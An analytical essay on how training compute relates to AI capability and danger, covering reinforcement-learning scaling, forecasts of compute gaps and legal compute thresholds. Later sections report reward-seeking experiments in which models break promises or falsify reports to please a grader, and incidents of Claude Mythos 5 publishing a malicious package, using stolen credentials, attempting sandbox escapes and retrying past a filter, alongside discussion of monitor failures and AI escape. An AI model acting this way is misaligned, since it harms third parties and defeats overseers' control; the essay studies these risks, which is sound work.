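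Reinforcement learning gives very sparse feedback. In the team's standard setup, each update uses 48 problems and 768 attempts of up to 14,336 tokens each. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that takes at most 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The same compute could pretrain the model on about 15 million tokens, with feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning provides only 768 scores, one per attempt. But each score reflects whether the model solved a problem, which is what the developer cares about, while most of the 15 million tokens would have little to do with problem-solving.

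Researchers often report reinforcement learning in GPU-hours (hours of running time on one chip), which don't convert neatly into FLOP. Khatri and colleagues write that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That percentage appears to compare chip time. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* warns that the same amount of FLOP may not take the same time in pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the percentage could be different if measured in FLOP.

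### How performance grows with reinforcement learning

For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute. R₀ is the model's score before that training, A is the score it would approach with unlimited compute, and C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of the gain from R₀ to A. B sets how steep the curve is, and some of the team's runs had a B of about 2. The table shows what a B of about 2 implies.

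| Compute as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 8% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 10 | 99% |

Nearly all the gain comes within two orders of magnitude (OOMs). In pretraining, by contrast, each OOM removes the same share of the remaining reducible loss.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extrapolated it to 100,000, and the model's actual scores stayed close to the prediction. The whole project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours.

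However, the ceiling depended on the method. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61, and repeated runs suggested an error margin of about 0.02. Longer answers and larger batches of problems slowed learning at first but led to a higher ceiling. So a method that looks better in a short run can be worse in a long one, and we can't tell how much reinforcement learning improved a company's model just from how much compute the company used for it.

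Most runs also stop long before the curve levels off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore compares the S-curve with a simpler formula, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. The simpler formula must fail eventually, since no model can solve more than 100% of problems, but a run that stops early gives little indication of when. Forecasts up to twice the compute used in the fit were highly reliable for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

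A doubling is only 0.3 OOMs. The longest extrapolation that Khatri's team highlights, for a larger model, went from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, or 0.45 OOMs. Forecasts over these ranges are useful to a company in the middle of a training run, but they are little help in predicting what happens across a gap of two OOMs.

### Is a FLOP of reinforcement learning worth a FLOP of pretraining?

The operations are the same, but there is no fixed exchange rate between what they buy.

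When reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, reinforcement learning produced large gains from relatively little compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, and that the new methods let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

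Reinforcement learning yields less improvement per unit of compute as developers scale it up. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published benchmark results to compare it with letting a model reason for longer. It typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the improvement from 100 times as much compute at run time. Ord thinks increases of that size were possible only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning, and that they will soon be impractical.

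Reinforcement learning's low starting point matters for a scale based on total training compute. For example, a developer might keep pretraining compute fixed and begin by using 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning.

| Increase in reinforcement learning | Total compute (pretraining = 1) | OOMs added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.01 | 0 |
| 10× | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| 100× | 2 | 0.30 |
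| 1,000× | 11 | 1.04 |
| 10,000× | 101 | 2.00 |

If reasoning training starts at 1% of pretraining compute, the first hundredfold increase only doubles total training compute, so a model could improve a great deal while hardly moving on a logarithmic compute scale. The next hundredfold increase raises the total by 1.7 orders of magnitude. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could scale reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to parity in eight months.

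Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies to Ord that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that reinforcement learning methods have probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3. If so, the 10,000-fold figure describes early methods. It is still the only measured figure of its kind here, but it is based on one company's models.

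The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the pretrained model. Khatri and colleagues' larger model overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. One FLOP of reinforcement learning on a strong pretrained model can therefore do as much as several on a weak one, so it is hard to estimate a model's abilities from the sum of its pretraining and reinforcement learning compute.

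### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search, but Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although the exact figures are uncertain. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT releases had been about two orders of magnitude apart in compute, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining to continue that pattern.

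Epoch attributes this to OpenAI putting its effort into post-training a smaller model. Applying the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size would have needed more experiments, time and problems to train on than OpenAI had. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding.

Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. By that measure, GPT-5 would rank above GPT-4.5, as expected. But research compute is a poor scale for comparing models, because nobody can consistently attribute a company's failed experiments to a particular model.

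GPT-4.5's results suggest that pretraining was still working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits the relation between pretraining compute and benchmark scores for eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months, then uses it to predict how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the compute. GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted, or better. On this evidence, GPT-5 was better than its compute implied.

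GPT-5 was an extreme case of a broader pattern. Epoch notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, or under half an OOM. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, but the models they produced were not always the best. Tracking progress by the training compute of the best models would have missed most of it.

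Less is known about the models of 2026. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in January that major gains were coming from more reinforcement learning, while pretraining continued to improve. Epoch had predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because reinforcement learning would soon be such a large part of training compute that scaling it up would substantially raise the total. GPT-6 has since come out, but there seems to be no public compute figure to test this prediction.

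### One model, many levels of ability

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and more tokens give it more chances to split a problem into parts, try a different approach or catch a mistake. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of working, which is one 25-billionth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Even very long reasoning uses negligible compute compared with training, unless millions of people use the model.

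Suppose a user can set a model to write anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer. By Ord's exchange rate, going from the lowest setting to the highest would improve the model's ability about as much as doing 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The model's training compute is the same at every setting, even though its ability varies widely.

Repeated attempts widen the range further. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

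1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. Repeated attempts help only if a person or program can tell which one worked. This is often easy when an attacker is looking for a software flaw, because they can try each candidate.

An estimate of how much training compute makes a model dangerous therefore needs to specify a budget for running the model. Evaluators who let a model write 1,000 tokens might conclude that it can't do something dangerous that it could do with 100,000 tokens and 500 attempts. The amount of training compute that makes a model dangerous can also change after training ends. Epoch points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Insofar as that comes from cheaper chips, the same model can do more for the same money a year later.

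Running a model for longer doesn't help if its chance of success on each attempt is zero. Epoch agrees with Ord that extra run-time compute is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve with it, but adds that reinforcement learning also makes some tasks possible that no amount of run-time compute had solved before.

### Tools and many agents

Tools let a model succeed without having the underlying skill. GPT-3 needed about 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training before it could add five-digit numbers reliably better than chance. A far smaller model that can write and run one line of code will get such sums right every time. Similarly, a model with a search engine doesn't need to memorise facts it can look up. Training compute includes any training the model needs to use tools well, but it doesn't measure how powerful the tools themselves are.

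Training compute also leaves out the number of agents. *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026) describes how OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and had an answer 88 hours later. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent. People dispute how far earlier work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster guided OpenAI to its starting point, so it is hard to say how much the number of agents contributed.

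One agent working for 100 years might have done better or worse than 10,000 working for four days. Agents working in parallel can explore many approaches at once, but they have to share what they find, and some steps can't start until others finish. Ord has asked how the power of such swarms grows with their size. Until that is known, nobody can convert the number of agents into an equivalent amount of training compute.

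### Dispositions can change too

Reinforcement learning can change both what an AI can do and what it tends to do, and whether the AI is dangerous depends on both.

Training after pretraining could make a model prioritize what its grader rewards over what its developers or users want. This is hard to observe because the two usually coincide. For example, a correct answer can both earn reward and help the user, so it doesn't show which the model was aiming for.

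In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking by changing what models believed about the preferences of the grader and OpenAI's leadership. They took saved copies from different stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

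The researchers then gave the models a programming task that they could finish only by using a restricted tool, which the models had promised a supervisor not to use. The table shows how often they broke that promise.

| Stage of the run | Believed the grader rewards completion | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

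The later model's honesty depended mostly on what it thought the grader wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, describes the same pattern in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

A further experiment counts against the explanation that the later model was just better at absorbing the documents. The team used documents describing harmless coding-style preferences and varied whose preferences they were. The model's sensitivity to the grader's preferences grew over the run, while its sensitivity to other authorities' preferences changed comparatively little.

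All these copies came from the same reinforcement learning run, so they share one pretraining loss. That number can't distinguish a model that mostly ignores its grader from one that will break a promise to satisfy its grader.

It is unclear how general the result is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One null result doesn't overturn the finding for o3, but it does suggest that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking and that the details of the training matter.

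The variety of training tasks may be one of those details. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, even if reward-seeking starts out very rare, enough variety makes it dominate by the end of training.

As a simplified example, suppose training consists of 1,000 updates spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. Training reinforces a habit that helps with only one kind 100 times, but it can reinforce the strategy of working out what the grader will reward 1,000 times. With 100 kinds of task, training reinforces each such habit only 10 times, but it can still reinforce the general strategy 1,000 times.

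Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. This may make such arguments easier to test, but for now the argument about variety is mostly theory. If it is right, two companies could train models with the same pretraining loss and the same total compute, and only the one that used more varied tasks would end up with a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model may do well on alignment tests because it tries to satisfy graders, and a developer might then pass the warning point without noticing.

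### The case for keeping the old scales

Pretraining may still determine how far the later stages can go. The best evidence comes from *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, which used chess because training across both stages is affordable there. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of written-out reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning they derived a joint law:

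R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, L is the pretraining loss, C_RL is the reinforcement learning compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of that compute. The function f gives R at C_ref. The function g depends on the model's parameters N and pretraining tokens T, and gives the number of points that each further tenfold increase in C_RL adds to R.

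Pretraining loss strongly predicted scores after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between the two rose in absolute value from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning to 0.99 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Models pretrained on more text also improved faster. The researchers saw the same pattern when they trained 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model on mathematics.

So pretraining loss still helps predict ability after later stages of training, at least when everything else stays the same. All the chess models had the same basic design, kind of data and reinforcement learning method, and these are the conditions under which loss also predicts ability before post-training. The law has a second input, C_RL. Two models with equal loss score the same only if they have had similar reinforcement learning, and companies rarely publish how much they used.

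It is less clear whether pretraining sets a hard limit on what a model can learn later. Earlier studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning only strengthens skills a model already has or also teaches it new ones. In chess, it did some of both. On easy puzzles, it mostly reinforced correct moves the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move instead.

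This may be why reinforcement learning greatly improved the models' first attempts but often did little for their chance of solving a puzzle in 16 attempts, for which more pretraining was often the better use of compute. How dangerous an AI is therefore depends partly on how many attempts it gets. An attacker searching for a software flaw can fail hundreds of times with little consequence, so pretraining may be a fair guide to what the model can achieve. An AI trying to escape its developer's control might get caught the first time it failed, so its success on the first attempt, which reinforcement learning improves, would matter most.

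The other defence is to count all training compute, whatever the stage. This works well if developers settle on a stable split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In the chess study's projections, the best share for reinforcement learning rose only from about 20% to 28% as models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters. Leaving reinforcement learning out would understate total compute by 0.10 OOMs at the lower share and 0.14 at the higher one, which hardly matters. On this view, GPT-5 came during a transition in which developers raised reinforcement learning's share from about 1% to a much higher level, and compute and ability should rise together again once that transition is over.

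The chess projections stop at 10²¹ FLOP, more than five orders of magnitude below Grok 4, and language models may have a different best split. Even if the split were stable, training compute would not account for run-time compute, tools or the number of agents. If more varied training tasks do encourage reward-seeking, a company could also make its next model more inclined to seek reward by changing the mix of tasks, without using more compute.

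## Estimates of how many orders of magnitude separate a warning from danger

None of the main published estimates covers the compute gap between the first detectable misalignment and an AI that nobody could contain. Forecasters have estimated other distances, such as how far the AI of 2020 was from transforming the economy. Anyone who wants a number for the compute gap has to use one of these as a substitute, so it matters where each one starts and ends and what evidence supports it.

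### Twelve OOMs from GPT-3

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She had in mind a model that could do almost any job a person can do remotely. Most of her estimate rests on the human brain. She guessed that the model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of thinking at human speed, ten times her central estimate for the brain itself, and that a network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Then

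training compute = F × H × n

Here F is the FLOP per second of thinking, and n is the number of data points the model needs, which grows with the model's parameter count. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of thinking that go into each data point.

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback almost immediately, while one learning to master new professions might have to work for a year to produce one data point. Changing H from a minute to a year multiplies the compute estimate by about 526,000, or 5.7 OOMs. Her median estimates run from about 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones.

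She also considered three other starting points, and gave each hypothesis a weight.

| Hypothesis | What sets the amount of compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network with data points of seconds to minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network with data points of hours to days | 30% |
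| Long horizon | A brain-like network with data points of months to years | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animals' brains computed over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than any of them predicts | 10% |

The combined distribution has a median near 10³⁵ FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts this twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020. The distribution's weights are judgement calls. Cotra thought there was an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of compute or less would be enough, but she could see how someone else might say a third.

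Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 projection that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors because engineers don't build minds the way evolution did. He also expected researchers to find a new approach long before anyone spent 10³⁵ FLOP on the current one. Such a discovery would not fit into Cotra's framework as a multiplier on old methods, just as more spending on the methods of 1900 could not have produced an aeroplane.

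Looking back in 2026, Astral Codex Ten finds that no such shift has happened and that the scaling trends have mostly held. Yudkowsky was still right that Cotra's dates were too late. She had expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, and Epoch AI's later figure was 200%. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year (1.03 orders of magnitude) instead of the 3.6-fold (0.56) she expected.

At the faster rate, developers crossed about six of the twelve OOMs between 2020 and 2026. That puts the best models near 10²⁹ FLOP on Cotra's scale, about two OOMs below her short-horizon median and nine below her long-horizon one. Her estimate of the rate was therefore wrong, but nobody knows yet whether her estimate of the distance was too. According to the retrospective, the anchors fit people's intuitive sense of how far AI is from the goal, which is weak evidence.

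Cotra has since revised her views more than once. By 2022, her median date for transformative AI had moved to 2040. One main reason was that she had lowered her estimate of how capable an AI must be to be transformative. She thought an AI that could automate most AI research would change the world almost as fast as one that could do nearly all remote work, and automating one field should take less compute than automating all of them.

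In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance in Planned Obsolescence that AI would almost fully automate AI research within the year, and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control. A month later, she wrote there that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". These later forecasts are probabilities for a calendar year and aren't tied to any amount of compute.

### From a fifth of cognitive work to all of it

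Davidson estimated the gap between two levels of AI capability, which is more useful for estimating the compute between a warning and danger. His effective FLOP gap is the extra effective compute needed to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

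| Evidence | Reasoning | Gap in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of current AI | Doing all tasks may take 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, and 10²⁷ would not be enough for 20% of them | under 9 |
| Language models | GPT-3 used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and two more improvements of that size might cross the gap | about 5 |
| Brains | A 10% larger brain goes with about 5 more IQ points, so a tenfold larger one might add 120 | about 2 |
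| Partial automation | If it is awkward to hand over part of a job, an AI that can usefully take the part may nearly be able to do the whole | smaller |
| Horizon length | Some tasks may need training with data points of a month instead of ten seconds | over 5 |

Each row relies on a large extrapolation. The estimate from language models depends on Davidson's impression of how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2. The estimate from brains extends a pattern among people, whose brains differ modestly in size, to a brain ten times larger. It gives two OOMs because a tenfold larger model might need a hundred times as much training compute. Davidson acknowledges that this estimate ignores an important difference between AI and people. An AI can be far better at some tasks than at others, so a fairly limited AI might already do 20% of tasks, which would make the gap wider.

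He calls the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". At 5%, one success such as automated driving could account for the whole share, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. If the share of tasks rose evenly over the four OOMs, by 20 percentage points per OOM, starting at 50% instead would shrink the gap to 2.5 OOMs.

Davidson believes that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, there would very likely be AI that could permanently disempower humanity if it tried. That makes his endpoint a likely upper limit for the danger point, which could come much earlier because an AI doesn't need to be good at every job to escape from a data centre.

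### What one OOM buys beyond the best humans

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research starts where Davidson stops, with AI that matches the best human professionals. He guesses that each further OOM of effective compute would give a developer three times as many copies, each running 1.25 times as fast and 1.2 standard deviations more skilled. Two OOMs would give nine times as many copies, 1.6 times the speed and 2.4 standard deviations of skill. A developer could instead trade some of the extra copies for more skill.

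The standard deviations refer to the spread of skill within a profession. In a profession of two million people, somebody four standard deviations above the median ranks about 63rd, and somebody five above would be slightly better than the best person. Greenblatt also considers a simpler measure, in which each OOM improves an AI's rank 20-fold. By that measure, one OOM would take an AI from 63rd place to about third, while a gain of 1.2 standard deviations would take it past everyone. He thinks ranks may be more accurate near the top of the human range and standard deviations beyond it.

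His figure of 1.2 comes with "huge error bars", and the evidence behind it shows why.

| Evidence | Standard deviations per OOM |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams | about 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests | about 1 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |
| AlphaGo Zero learning Go | 2 to 4 |

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the main SAT sections, 1.2 on the LSAT law school test and 1.9 on a calculus exam. Greenblatt estimates that the two models are 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute apart, which implies an average gain of about one standard deviation per OOM. The gain varies almost fourfold between exams.

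In the contests, each of OpenAI's reasoning models did about one standard deviation better than the one before. Greenblatt takes each step to be roughly a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. If reinforcement learning started at 1% of pretraining compute, the two steps added only 0.3 OOMs to total training compute, and the gain would be nearly seven standard deviations per OOM. This evidence therefore supports a figure near one standard deviation per OOM only if a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute counts as a full OOM of training compute.

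The comparison with brains starts from the finding that people whose brains are one standard deviation (about 12%) larger than average tend to have IQs 0.3 standard deviations higher. A tenfold increase in size equals about 20 successive 12% increases, which gives 6 standard deviations. If a developer splits the extra compute between a larger model and more data, the model grows only about threefold and the gain drops to 3 standard deviations. People with larger brains may also differ in other ways that raise IQ, such as being younger or having fewer harmful mutations, so size itself may explain less of the difference.

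Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations from 2.7 times as much compute, or more than 4 per order of magnitude. But two points in one run make a poor comparison, because a developer with less compute would have chosen a smaller network and tuned it for the shorter run. AI also took longer to pass through the human range in Go than this rate implies. Greenblatt thinks the figure might be closer to 1 if the program couldn't search ahead while playing.

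If an AI becomes dangerous at three standard deviations above the best humans, that point is 2.5 OOMs beyond top human level at Greenblatt's preferred rate, 0.75 OOMs at the highest rate from Go, and 0.5 OOMs at the highest rate from brains. All three figures are extrapolations past the range where anyone can compare an AI's skill with people's.

Gains from training compute can also be measured by the length of the tasks an AI can finish. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* fits this relationship to published models and finds a fivefold increase in task length per OOM. At that rate, an AI that can finish tasks that take a person a working day would need 1.9 more OOMs to finish month-long tasks and 3.4 more to finish year-long tasks. The fit is loose, and task length followed a model's release date more closely than its training compute, probably because newer models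 also use better methods.

Epoch AI has tried to avoid using either brains or people as reference points. Its forecasting model uses scaling laws to bound the compute that a transformative AI would need, but the endpoint is still economic.

### How moving the endpoints changes the gap

| Estimate | Start | End | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | GPT-3 | Transformative AI | about 12 OOMs, at 2020 methods |
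| Davidson | AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that can do all of them | about 4 OOMs of effective compute, range 1 to 8 |
| Redwood Research | AI as good as top professionals | None | 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, with more copies and speed |

The starting points of these estimates are unrelated to misalignment, and the endpoints aren't defined by whether people could contain the AI. Using Davidson's four OOMs as the compute gap assumes, without any particular reason, that misalignment first becomes detectable in AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work and that containment fails only when AI can do all of it.

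The running example of a warning at 10²⁷ FLOP and danger at 10²⁹ shows how much depends on these choices.

| What changes | Warning (FLOP) | Danger (FLOP) | Compute gap D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10²⁷ | 10²⁹ | 2 |
| Better tests reveal the problem in a smaller model | 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ | 3 |
| Models hide the problem for longer | 3 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁹ | 0.5 |
| Weak security lets a less capable AI escape | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | 1 |
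| Models hide the problem and security is weak | 3 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁸ | −0.5 |

In the last row the gap is negative, so the first AI that nobody could contain arrives before anyone can detect misalignment. The relationship between compute and ability is the same in every row, and only the tests, the models' behaviour and the security differ. We can't learn about any of these three from estimates based on brains or exam scores.

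### Can an incident mark the warning point?

Anthropic's incidents are a good test of whether anyone could place a real warning on a compute scale. In each, Claude had to break into a machine and find a piece of secret text as a security exercise. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

The incident that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

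The four incidents may not have been the first warning. Somebody looking for the first sign of reckless behaviour would place the warning earlier, because Anthropic had already described milder versions of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in its reports on previous models. But the models in the four incidents never pursued anything beyond the exercise and never tried to hide what they had done, so somebody waiting for an AI with goals of its own would say the warning hasn't come yet. Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots".

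Detection also depended on luck. Anthropic's audits before release didn't reveal misalignment this severe because they had never included a security exercise with mixed signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. A contractor's configuration error created those conditions by accident. When Anthropic then built a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, so a similar test could have detected the problem earlier.

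Even with the transcripts, Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers reran the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An automated monitor had a similar problem, flagging about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning.

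Training choices that use little compute also changed how the models behaved. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early versions of tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish something within the rules. Anthropic released the other version, which employees found more usable, and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with more of these tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, this copy averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

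Newer models don't consistently behave worse than older ones either. The next table shows how often six models tried to break out of a restricted test environment.

| Model | Runs with an attempted escape |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

If there were a level of compute beyond which models become reckless, Mythos 5.1 should be at least as reckless as Mythos 5. (It may also be better at noticing that the test is a simulation, and Anthropic is cautious about the results for that reason.)

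What outsiders know also depends on disclosure. OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) followed nine days later. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident with Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also discusses. The January case became public only in September, and that disclosure alone moved Anthropic's earliest known incident back to an older model.

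With enough information from Anthropic, an analyst could give the training compute of each model involved. That would place the models on the compute scale, but not the warning, because a model trained with the same compute on different tasks might not have caused an incident, and the same model would not have caused one in a properly isolated test.

### What the danger point depends on

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that Anthropic called an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because a model that misbehaves less often can still do more harm when it does. The amount of harm depends partly on the model's skill and partly on its surroundings.

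Defences are one part of those surroundings. The models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the safeguards the company puts on its products, as is normal in security tests. Anthropic later checked what those safeguards would have done. One filter, which blocks hacking, would have stopped all three incidents that the company studied in depth. Another, which reviews each action an agent proposes, would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the actions of an internal research model with roughly the same capabilities as Mythos 5. How hard a given model is to contain could therefore depend on the setting.

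These results may also overstate how well containment works. When the filter blocked Mythos 5, the model made fairly simple changes and tried again. The danger point concerns an AI actively trying to defeat its safeguards, and nobody can infer from these tests how much compute that would take.

Access to chips matters too, because it determines how many copies of itself an AI can run. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁷ FLOP over 100 days to train a model with 100 billion active parameters. One copy that writes 50 tokens a second uses 10¹³ FLOP per second. The training cluster performs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, enough for nearly 12 million copies if it wrote text as efficiently as it trained. Writing text is less efficient, so the real number would be lower. If the model escaped to 1,000 rented A100 chips running at 30% of their peak speed, it could run about 9,000 copies.

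The number of copies differs more than a thousandfold between these cases, although training compute is the same. Nine thousand copies might be few enough for defenders to find and shut down. Davidson makes a similar distinction for the economy, where an AI may be able to do a task long before there are enough copies to replace everyone who does it.

A useful claim about the danger point would therefore have to describe a situation. For example, security experts could argue about, and partly test, the claim that a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP could get out of a particular data centre, past its monitors, and reach a given number of chips. If the claim were only that danger begins at 10²⁸ FLOP, they would lack most of the information they need to assess it.

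### The legal lines at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP

Two laws set thresholds for training compute. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has presumed that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

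Lawmakers use these two thresholds to decide which companies have to assess and report risks. Neither is an estimate of a warning point or a danger point, so the one OOM between them doesn't measure the distance from a warning to danger. The thresholds also stay fixed while training compute grows. The EU's threshold is 1.5 OOMs above GPT-3, which was released in 2020, and 1.7 OOMs below Grok 4. Better methods have also made models trained with the threshold amount of compute more capable.

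More models also exceed a fixed compute threshold as training runs grow. Epoch AI has projected how many notable models will exceed various thresholds by 2030. The projection depends on investment in the largest training run, the number of models released each year and how many of them use nearly as much compute as the largest.

Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that fixed compute thresholds are likely to fail. The relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and setting a fixed threshold requires predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier, and much of the improvement comes from work after pretraining. Hooker would prefer thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes and combined with other measures of risk.

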